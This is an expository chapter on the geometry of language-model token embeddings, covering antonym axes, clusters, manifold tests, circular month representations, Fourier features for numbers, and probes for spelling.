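Spaces and frequency are properties of text. To look for properties of the things words refer to, Kozlowski and colleagues built axes from antonyms. For each of 28 properties they chose ten pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and computed

$$d_f = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{a_j^+ - a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+ - a_j^- \rVert},$$

where $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair $j$. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words share, including the centroid. Dividing by the length keeps a pair of words that lie far apart from counting more than a pair that lie close together. A token's score on the axis is the cosine between its embedding and $d_f$.

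They compared these scores, for the 301 words that were single tokens, with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated words on the same scales. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale. In Gemma-3 models of three sizes, the correlation between embedding scores and average ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the property. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models showed similar but moderately weaker results. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half the variance in the ratings and one of 0.3 for only 9%, so some axes match the properties they are named after much better than others. Noise in the ratings lowers all the correlations.

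Many pairs of axes are close to a right angle, but many others overlap, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs with a high cosine tend to be scales on which people give similar ratings (the correlation is 0.76 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model). Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening the table, which stretches it so that every direction has the same variance and removes much of the overlap. This lowered the average correlation with the ratings by about a fifth. The overlap between "soft" and "kind" therefore seems to be part of what the table has learned about these words.

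Because of the overlaps, three principal components account for 40% to 55% of the variance in the 28 scores, compared with 11% if the scores were uncorrelated and varied equally. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that human ratings also reduce largely to three components, which they named evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Gemma's first component is also evaluation, and its third roughly matches activity. Its second isn't potency, but runs from words like "plain" and "bland" to words like "spicy" and "vibrant". These three components summarise only the scores on 28 scales chosen for a questionnaire, and the embedding table as a whole has far more than three dimensions.

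To test whether the model uses the axes, Kozlowski and colleagues moved tokens along them. They took a token's embedding, added a step along $d_f$ with 35% of the embedding's length, and rescaled the result to the original length. If the axis is at right angles to the embedding, the result still has a cosine of 0.94 with the original. They then asked the model which of two opposites it associated more with the token, for instance "kind" or "cruel" for "winter". Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to answer "kind".

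Geometry predicts this side effect. A step of length $c$ along $d_f$ changes the dot product with another axis $d_g$ by $c\,(d_f \cdot d_g)$, so nearly a third of the step carries over if the two axes have a cosine of 0.3. The side effect on the model's answers also grew with the cosine between the axes, reaching about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model. Positions along these axes therefore influence the model's answers about a word. But the answer words were the same antonyms that defined the axes, and a step towards "kind" makes the embedding of "winter" more similar to that of "kind". The model might favour the answer whose embedding resembles the word's, without using kindness as a property more generally.

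### Clusters that contain opposites

An axis needs opposites to lie apart, yet compared with most pairs of words they lie close together. Korun ran k-means with 40 clusters on the embedding tables of GPT-2 small and medium and nine models from the BERT family and its relatives. The study left out word pieces and kept only whole words, 30,932 of them in GPT-2, or about 770 per cluster. (Korun's eventual aim is to detect false statements by language models from such clusters, but the paper doesn't test a detector.)

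Korun reports, as evidence that the clusters are real, that tokens have an average cosine of 0.50 with the centre of their own cluster and 0.29 with the other centres. The difference is positive in all eleven models, but it would probably be positive even if the embeddings had no clusters, because k-means assigns each token to a centre near it. Korun also compared the members of a cluster with one another and found that they were often not significantly more similar than tokens in general. The two results are compatible. If two tokens each have a cosine of 0.5 with their cluster's centre and nothing else in common, their cosine with each other is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is no higher than the average cosine between tokens in GPT-2.

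Korun then looked at 231 pairs of antonyms. Antonyms like "hot" and "cold" often fall into the same cluster because they share a topic, in this case temperature. Pairs that shared a cluster had cosines of 0.65 to 0.75, while pairs split between clusters had cosines of 0.40 to 0.50. K-means creates part of this gap by grouping nearby vectors, but 0.65 is still high for these models. Cosines this far above 0.25 are evidence against Korun's suggestion that clusters are loose because they contain opposites, which are dissimilar.

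Training helps explain why the embeddings of "hot" and "cold" lie close together. Soup, weather and coffee can all be hot or cold, and a sentence containing one word usually still makes sense with the other, so the model needs to process both tokens in nearly the same way. Closeness between two embeddings is therefore evidence that their tokens have similar uses. The tokens may have the same meaning, have opposite meanings or belong to the same category.

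Antonyms with similar embeddings can still differ along a shared axis. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7 are 0.77 apart, and the difference can point the same way for several pairs. Korun tested for this within clusters by finding the main direction among the antonym differences and dividing the cluster's extent along it by the cluster's average radius. The average ratio for each model was between 0.87 and 1.11, and Korun takes this to mean that polarity is a dominant feature of these clusters. However, only 3 to 11 of the 40 clusters in each model had the two or more antonym pairs that the calculation needs. Korun also tried only 40 clusters, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that number.

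### Reading neighbour lists in recent models

Korun's models date from 2018 to 2021, and their embeddings are packed more tightly than those of recent models. In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the input embeddings of eight newer models, four that write text from left to right and four that generate it by diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it. For each model, they compared 4,096 random tokens with the rest of the vocabulary, without subtracting the centroid. The average cosine was between 0.016 and 0.030, and in every model at least 94.8% of pairs had a cosine within 0.1 of zero. The table compares four of these models with Luisto's figures for GPT-2 small.

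| Model | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Other tokens with cosine above 0.3, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.270 | 0.054 | over 12,000 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.042 | 5.0 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.030 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.020 | 1.8 |

A cosine of 0.3 is close to the average in GPT-2 but 13 standard deviations above it in Qwen3-8B. The difference comes largely from the centroid. Jia and colleagues consider the case in which all embeddings, scaled to length 1, have the same shared component. The cosine between two tokens is then

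$$a = \rho + (1 - \rho)\,a',$$

where $\rho$ is the squared length of the shared component and $a'$ is the cosine between the parts that remain when it is removed. With $\rho = 0.27$ for GPT-2, a cosine of 0.3 shrinks to 0.04 and one of 0.5 shrinks to 0.32. This is only an approximation, because real tokens contain different amounts of the shared component. The cause of the change in newer models is unclear. Age alone doesn't explain it, since RoBERTa's base model had an average of only 0.02 in 2019.

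With the shared component nearly gone, even low cosines can be informative. In Qwen3-8B, the median token has a cosine of 0.21 with its nearest neighbour. Among 130,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07, so the resemblance is not due to chance. It is still slight, because the neighbour's direction accounts for just 4% of the token's squared length. The average Qwen3-8B token has fewer than one neighbour above 0.3, so a list of its ten nearest neighbours consists mostly of tokens that have little in common with it. Without the cosines, such a list looks just like one from Moonlight, where the average token has twelve neighbours above 0.3.

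### Testing whether the table is smooth

Some methods treat the embeddings as points on a smooth surface and measure distances along it. They assume the surface is a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up and, if it is in one piece, has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of the Earth, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. Any finite set of points lies on some manifold that bends sharply enough, so a test of whether the embeddings lie on a manifold has to limit the bending. This limit is expressed as the reach, which is large for a surface that bends gently.

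Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, devised a test for individual tokens. The null hypothesis is that the token's neighbourhood is a piece of a manifold with a given reach. Let $N(r)$ be the number of tokens within distance $r$. For tokens spread over a line this number grows in proportion to $r$, for a sheet in proportion to $r^2$, and for a $d$-dimensional manifold

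$$N(r) \approx C r^d, \qquad \log N(r) \approx \log C + d \log r.$$

A plot of $\log N$ against $\log r$ should therefore be a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the slope changes significantly at a distance below the reach, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token.

A more lenient null hypothesis, that the points lie on a fibre bundle, allows the dimension to differ between two scales. For example, points scattered over a long, narrow strip look two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from farther away, so the slope falls as the radius grows. For a fibre bundle the slope may fall but not rise, so the test rejects this hypothesis too if it finds a significant rise.

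Tests at a significance level of 0.001 rejected the manifold hypothesis 68 times among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 54 times among Pythia-6.9B's 50,254. They rejected it 33 times for Llemma-7B and 40 times for Mistral-7B, which share a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens. They rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis 19 times for GPT-2, three times for Mistral, once for Llemma and never for Pythia.

These counts need care, because 50,257 tests at a level of 0.001 would produce about 50 false rejections, and 32,016 tests would produce about 32. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing, but the number of failures in each model is close to what uncorrected tests would give if no tokens were irregular. The smallest p-values are better evidence. GPT-2's is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is still below 0.002 after multiplying by the number of tokens, and the same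 calculation gives less than 0.01 for each of the other models. A single real failure is enough to reject the hypothesis for a whole table, so the general conclusion looks sounder than the lists of failing tokens.

Robinson and colleagues also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much from token to token. In GPT-2, the median estimate at small radii is 389, but a quarter of the estimates are below 20 and a quarter are above 531. The high estimates rest on a very narrow range of distances, because in 389 dimensions a 1% increase in the radius multiplies the number of tokens inside it by 48.

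The failing tokens in GPT-2 include " laughable", " nuance", " playground", "chemist" and "aunder". Of the 68 listed, 45 can only begin a word, but the same is true of many GPT-2 tokens that pass. Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregularities may occur at words with several meanings or grammatical roles, such as " affect" and " monitor", or at fragments of such words ("aunder" is part of "launder"). However, they don't compare how often ambiguous words fail and pass, and many English words are ambiguous. Llemma and Mistral share a vocabulary, but their lists of failing tokens have no English word in common. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to training, though tokens rejected by chance would also differ between models.

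They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will get less stable responses. This rests on a theorem about typical transformers, according to which irregularities in the input carry through to the output if the number $m$ of output tokens satisfies

$$\frac{2wd}{\ell} < m \le w,$$

where $w$ is the length of the context, $\ell$ is the width of the embeddings and $d$ is the dimension of a smooth space that contains all the tokens. With the median dimensions at small radii, Mistral and Pythia can meet this condition. GPT-2 can't, because it would need 1,038 output tokens and its context holds only 1,024. The study doesn't measure how stable any model's responses are.

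For research on embeddings, a failed test is mainly a warning about tools that fit a surface. UMAP, a popular program for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, fits a manifold to any data and gives no warning if the data don't lie on one. Distances along such a surface may have little to do with meaning, and a single dimension estimate for the whole table can mislead. The test can also reject a surface that is sharply curved but unbroken, because it assumes a reach that Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. Word-pair axes, cosine rankings and k-means don't assume a smooth surface, so they don't depend on the test's outcome.

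## Circles and periodic patterns among token embeddings

A word-pair axis suits a property that runs from one extreme to another, such as soft to hard. Months form a cycle, because January follows December. If a model represents each month as similar to its two neighbours and unlike the month half a year away, the twelve vectors can lie on a circle but not on a straight line. In 2025 Engels and colleagues found such circles inside language models for months and weekdays.

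### Why the months form a circle

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these circles to a regularity in ordinary text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how many months apart they are, so January and February appear together about as often as June and July.

Their proof concerns word-embedding models such as word2vec, which have no layers and learn one vector per word from counts of which words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short window, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. The matrix

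$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

is positive for pairs that co-occur more often than chance and negative for pairs that avoid each other. It is close to $\log (P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, a standard measure of association. Training makes the dot products of the word vectors approximate $M$.

The best approximation uses the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers $v$, one per word, that $M$ only rescales, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ gives one coordinate of the embeddings, in which word $i$ has the value $\sqrt{\lambda}\,v(i)$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore account for most of the variation among the vectors.

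If co-occurrence depends only on distance, each row of the twelve-month matrix is the row above shifted by one place. Every matrix of this kind has the same eigenvectors, which are waves around the year. Suppose, for simplicity, that each month co-occurs only with the months just before and after it, so $M$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. Number the months $j = 0, \dots, 11$ and take the wave $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$, which completes $k$ cycles in a year. Multiplying by $M$ replaces the value at each month by the sum of the values at its two neighbours:

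$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(j+1)}{12} + \cos\frac{2\pi k(j-1)}{12} = 2\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12}\,\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}.$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by $2\cos(2\pi k/12)$, so that number is its eigenvalue. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue.

| Cycles per year ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.73 | −2 |

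The wave with $k = 0$ is constant. It gives every month the same value, and it disappears when one subtracts the months' average. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the pair with $k = 1$, which places month $j$ at a point proportional to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12}\right).$$

These twelve points lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. The pair with $k = 2$ adds a second circle, about three quarters the size of the first. The months go around it twice a year, so January and July fall at the same point. In a three-dimensional plot of the first circle and one coordinate of the second, the months lie along the rim of a saddle, a shape several researchers have compared to a Pringle.

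A model with one table of vectors leaves out the waves with negative eigenvalues, because $\sqrt{\lambda}$ would not be a real number. Word2vec has two tables, one for the word and one for its context, and there a wave's weight depends on the size of $\lambda$ regardless of sign. In the example, the largest non-constant wave would then be $k = 6$, which alternates between +1 and −1 from month to month. This happens only because no month in the example co-occurs with itself. If $M$ were 2 on the diagonal, every eigenvalue would rise by 2, none would be negative, and the waves that form the circle would again be the largest non-constant ones.

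With two tables, an invertible change of basis can also squash the circle into an ellipse without changing the fit to $M$. Karkada and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training starts from two random tables related by a rotation.

### From word embeddings to language models

In English Wikipedia, the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. With exponential decay, every wave has a positive eigenvalue that shrinks as $k$ grows, so slow waves dominate. When Karkada and colleagues computed word embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the months formed the expected circle except for "May", which is also a verb. They left "May" out when computing the principal components.

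Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts waves that don't complete a whole number of cycles. Plotted against each other, the first two waves form an open horseshoe instead of a circle. The embeddings for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves closely, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years aren't interchangeable with other years.

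The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues set every month-to-month entry of $M$ to zero, as if the months occurred independently of one another. Their order can be recovered from how often they co-occur with other words. "Ski", for instance, co-occurs more with December than with August. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Many words in the vocabulary vary with the seasons, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects the wave pattern that all of those words share.

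All the proofs are about word-embedding models, and most also require enough dimensions to reproduce $M$ in full. For larger models the evidence is observational. Karkada and colleagues found similar circles and curves in Gemma 2 2B, but they measured the residual stream after each block, using prompts such as "The month of the year is May", and did not analyse the embedding matrix. The difference probably matters for "May", which stayed off the circle in every layer when the prompt was the month alone. With the full sentence, this distortion faded from layer to layer. A token's row in the embedding matrix does not depend on context, so one would expect "May" to be off the circle there too.

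The theorem still makes circles plausible in a transformer's embedding matrix, though it does not guarantee them. A transformer with no layers also fits statistics of word pairs, in this case how often one token follows another. But those frequencies depend on word order, which $M$ does not record, and in a deeper model the layers also help predict the next token.

### Chords and stars

Shifting every month forward by the same number of places leaves the co-occurrence matrix roughly unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. A group is a collection of reversible changes that can be combined, such as all shifts of the calendar. If the changes in a group leave $M$ unchanged, the coordinates of the word embeddings are entries of the group's irreducible representations, which are the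 smallest matrices that combine in the same way as the changes. For the calendar, these are the waves already described. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found a median step of 31 degrees per month on the first circle and 66 on the second, where exact symmetry would give 30 and 60.

Their new example is the set of 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Here the changes are transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion, which swaps major and minor. A matrix with exactly this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the real matrix. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords, and the strongest pair follows the circle of fifths from music theory. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions is 0.98.

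The third example is the night sky. If the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them, their embeddings should consist of spherical harmonics, which are waves on a sphere. The three slowest-varying harmonics place each star at its position on a globe. Storan and colleagues report this pattern in the activations of five of seven language models and, less clearly, in word embeddings computed from four stargazing guides. For the guides, the average cosine to the true positions is 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the positions are shuffled. However, they chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because the co-occurrences in them already correlated with true positions, so the result shows that some text has this structure but not that it is common. These theorems, too, apply only to word embeddings.

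### Measuring periodic patterns in numbers

Number tokens have an order, like years, and a decimal notation that repeats every ten numbers. To look for repetition, researchers apply a discrete Fourier transform along the number index. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, and let there be $N$ numbers in total, starting from 0. For each frequency $\nu = 0, \tfrac1N, \tfrac2N, \dots$ the transform computes two weighted sums over all the numbers,

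$$c_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \cos(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n), \qquad s_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_n \sin(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n).$$

Each sum is a vector with as many coordinates as an embedding. The power at frequency $\nu$ is the sum of their squared lengths, and it is large if the embeddings rise and fall with a period of $1/\nu$. A spike at period $T$ means that the power at $\nu = 1/T$ is higher than at neighbouring frequencies. Rotating the embedding table doesn't change the power.

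A coordinate that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so its power is zero except at frequencies that are multiples of 0.1, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. One would therefore expect spikes at these periods from decimal notation.

### A model that adds on a circle

The clearest case of a pattern in an embedding matrix leading researchers to explain a model's algorithm comes from a tiny model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, giving the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. The model had token embeddings of 128 numbers, separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and no normalisation layers. It trained on 30% of all possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

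A Fourier transform of its embedding matrix showed substantial weight at only six of 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the rest of the model did with them:

1. The embedding matrix turns each number $a$ into the pairs $\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a)$ for a few values of $k$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each pair is a point on a circle, and adding 1 to $a$ turns it by the angle $w_k$.
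2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, they compute $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ as $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, and they use the corresponding formula for the sine. The result is the point for $a+b$.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer $c$ a score that is a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the different values of $k$.

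Every cosine in the last step equals 1 for the correct answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers would score almost as high. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the 113 in a full turn. With $k = 35$, the same answer gets −0.99. Adding the cosines for several frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than any other.

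Five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's scores. Removing those five reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The embedding matrix also contained a sixth frequency that played no significant part in later steps, but nobody could have known this from the matrix alone. The embeddings were useful for deciding what to look for, but explaining the model also required the weights of every later step.

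### Periods in pretrained models

Pretrained language models have similar patterns, although nobody trained them specifically to add. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models had them too. A GPT-2 XL trained from random weights on only addition problems had no such spikes in its number embeddings.

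GPT-2 small, trained from random weights to add numbers up to 260, reached a test accuracy of only 53.95%. When it used the pretrained model's token embeddings, kept frozen, and every other layer again started from random weights, it reached 100% and trained much faster. The result was the same for five random seeds.

Zhou and colleagues transplanted the whole embedding table, so their result shows that pretrained embeddings contain something a new model can use for addition, but not that the periodic part is responsible. The new model also received information about the size of each number and embeddings for the words in the problems, and it had fewer weights to learn. A more specific test would remove the periodic components before the transplant.

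Zhou and colleagues removed periodic components from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in a GPT-2 XL fine-tuned on addition. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1% without the short periods and to 5.9% without the long periods. The errors are consistent with the two kinds of layer doing different parts of the addition. Removing short periods from only the attention layers produced errors of less than 6, while removing long periods from the MLP layers produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. So the model uses periodic features to add, but this experiment did not alter the embeddings.

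Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined periods and size in one formula. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they approximated the vector for a number $a$ by a matrix times

$$\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big).$$

With a single period, this is an ordinary helix, which circles as it moves along a line. Learned position vectors can also form a helix. With four periods, the curve moves around several circles at once as it moves along the line. The data clearly showed periods of 2, 5 and 10, and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 as the fourth partly because numbers are written in base 10.

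To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers replaced the residual stream at a number with the fitted vector and measured how much this raised the score of the correct sum. In GPT-J, the fitted vector had 86% of the effect of the real one, more than a fit using the same number of principal components. The helix fit did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including integer division.

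This helix describes the residual stream, not the embedding table. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the output of the first block because earlier work had found that block important for numbers, and they report a much better fit there than on the embeddings. The embeddings have the periods, but the first block seems to be largely responsible for arranging them into the shape that later layers use.

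### A spike does not make the last digit readable

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 nearly everywhere they looked, including in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The spikes also appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, so they do not on their own show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

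To compare models fairly, Fu and colleagues trained several models, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, using a tokenizer that makes every number from 0 to 999 a single token. They then trained linear probes on the embedding of each number $n$ to predict the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. For $T = 2$ the remainder shows whether $n$ is even, and for $T = 10$ it is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect probe.

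The transformer scored 96 on even or odd and 85 on the last digit, and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, scored 95 and 78. The list of frequencies stayed at chance on both. So did an LSTM, an older recurrent network, although it had more power than the transformer at the frequencies for period 10.

A theorem in the study explains how this is possible. Sort the numbers into $T$ classes by remainder. The matrix $S_B$ describes how the class averages spread around the overall average, and $S_W$ describes how individual numbers spread around the average of their own class. Let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$. Then

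$$\operatorname{tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N},$$

where the trace on the left is the total variance of the class averages. The power therefore measures how far apart the averages lie. If it is zero, all the averages coincide and the probe, a logistic regression, has nothing to learn from. If it is positive, the averages differ, but $\Phi_T$ contains no information about $S_W$, so the classes may still overlap almost completely.

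Fu and colleagues prove that large power is not enough for a linear classifier to recover the remainder. They construct embeddings with a single coordinate by writing $n = r + Tm$, where $r$ is the remainder, and setting $e(n) = Ar + Bm$. For $T = 10$, $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, this gives $e(n) = n$. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains every last digit about equally often. For the numbers 0 to 999, no such classifier can get more than 10.9% right. Yet the power $\Phi_{10}$ is 8,250, and multiplying all the embeddings by a constant can make it arbitrarily large.

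However, the number line has just as much power at the frequencies next to these, so its spectrum wouldn't show a spike at period 10. In a second example, which does have a spike, each of 1,000 numbers gets a random value with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.2 if the number is even or minus 0.2 if it is odd. The power at period 2 is then about 40 times that of a typical frequency, but the best threshold correctly identifies only 58% of the numbers as even or odd. The Fourier transform adds up the small difference over all 1,000 numbers, while the probe has to classify each number separately.

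Real embeddings have many coordinates, so a probe can use a direction in which the classes differ but numbers within each class vary little. The highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction is the largest eigenvalue of $S_W^{-1}S_B$. For the last digit, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. Stretching the embeddings along one direction can make a spike larger, but it doesn't change this ratio, because it scales the differences between classes and the spread within them by the same factor.

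The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies, so its number embeddings may contain little besides how common each number is. GPT-2's embeddings also vary with token frequency, which is another reason not to treat a spike in the spectrum as evidence that a model has learned about digits.

### What makes the last digit readable

Fu and colleagues then altered the training text, or how it was presented to the model, and trained the same transformer again after each change. All the versions had nearly the same spikes, but the probes for the last digit gave very different results.

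| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random by its overall frequency | about 0 |

The last row shows that token frequencies alone can produce the spikes. Readable digits require context, both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3.

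The network's design also matters. Giving the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's raised its score for the last digit from chance to 39. The optimiser had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent optimiser, and 72.1 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

All eight large pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V3, scored above 99 for the last digit. Remainders that don't follow from the last digit are harder. For division by 7, GPT-2 small and the Llama models were at chance, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 84.4.

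GPT-2's embeddings have both spikes and readable digits, so these results make it unclear which of the two helped in the transplant experiment. Fu and colleagues offer some evidence that readability is what helps. They fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition, one trained on the original text and one on the text with randomly redrawn numbers. Both had spikes, but the one trained on the original text learned much faster. This evidence is limited because the two models differed in all their layers, not only their embeddings.

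Training on addition alone can also produce readable digits, depending on the tokenizer. When models added numbers of up to nine digits and each token covered three digits, every output token was a sum modulo 1,000, sometimes with a carry. These models developed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and their probes were nearly perfect. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the models didn't need modular arithmetic. Their spectrum varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the probes stayed near chance. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found no spikes in the GPT-2 XL they trained from scratch, whose answers never exceeded 520 and were all single tokens.

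## What a probe can recover from one token's vector

The last-digit probes recovered the last digit from a number's embedding using a weighted sum of its coordinates. Researchers may draw three different conclusions from such a result. A property is decodable from a vector if some function computes it, even for tokens not used to choose the function. The property is laid out simply if a simple function, such as the score along one direction, is enough. The model uses the property if changing it in the vector changes the model's output accordingly.

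A property can be decodable without being linearly separable. Suppose four groups of tokens have embeddings near (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the property holds when both coordinates have the same sign. The product of the coordinates is positive exactly when the property holds, but no straight line separates the two classes. Even if a property is linearly separable, the layers may not use it, just as they may not use a named column.

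### Linear probes, stronger probes and controls

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes $w \cdot e + b$ from the embedding $e$ and predicts yes if the result is positive. Training sets the offset $b$ and the weight vector $w$, which is the same size as the embedding. A non-linear probe is usually a small MLP, which can also approximate products and other non-linear combinations of coordinates.

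Both kinds of probe can memorise the labels of their training tokens. Every token has its own vector, so a flexible enough function can return any label for any token. Even a linear probe can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling of 769 random vectors in 768 dimensions. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out tokens, and careful ones keep related words out of the training set, since a probe trained on "dog" can easily label "dogs". They also run the same probe on control vectors. Its accuracy on random vectors measures how much it gets from the labels alone, and its accuracy on static word vectors such as GloVe's measures how much it gets from word co-occurrence.

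Success with a stronger probe is weaker evidence about what the vector contains, because the probe can supply more of the information itself. If a vector only marks a word as an adverb, a probe that has learned English spelling can still predict that the word ends in "ly". At the extreme, a probe could identify the token and look up the answer, which would only show that different tokens have different vectors. Failure is more informative with a strong probe, because it suggests that the property is absent or very hard to extract.

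### Two early spelling probes

Spelling is a good test because a token's letters never depend on context, so an embedding could in principle contain all of them. But the model receives only the token's number, so it must learn the letters from how tokens occur in text.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small transformer as a probe to spell tokens, predicting each letter from the token's embedding and the letters before it. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the held-out tokens exactly from GPT-2 medium's embeddings, 31.8% from RoBERTa-large's, and 40.9% from those of AraBERT, an Arabic model. It spelled none from random vectors.

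About half of this success depended on similar tokens in the training set. When Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours and all forms of the same word from that set, the score for GPT-2 fell to 16.5%. The probe could still have got most letters right. If errors were independent, a probe that got each letter right 75% of the time would spell only about 18% of six-letter tokens exactly.

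The probe can do much better when the vectors contain the spelling. Itzhak and Levy trained a separate set of embeddings to spell, and a new probe then spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens from them. They also initialized RoBERTa-large with such embeddings, but the advantage disappeared within the first 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps. By contrast, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports consistent gains on standard benchmarks from building character-level structure into token embeddings.

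Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, tested an easier task, predicting whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one MLP probe per letter on equal numbers of tokens with and without it, and kept forms of the same word on the same side of an 80–20 split. They reported average F1 scores, which penalise both missed letters and false alarms, of 93.7 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 84.3 for GPT-2 small and about 50 for random vectors.

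Those averages are too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the headline figures apply only to the letter "z". The 2022 study's breakdown by letter supports this, with GPT-J scoring only 83 to 86 for "a", "e", "o" and "u". Sato and Sasano also corrected for token length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter and length is easy to read from an embedding. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* describes a single direction for length, found by linear regression. With equal lengths in both classes, accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J, 75.5% for GPT-2 and 67.1% for BERT.

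### Where the letters come from

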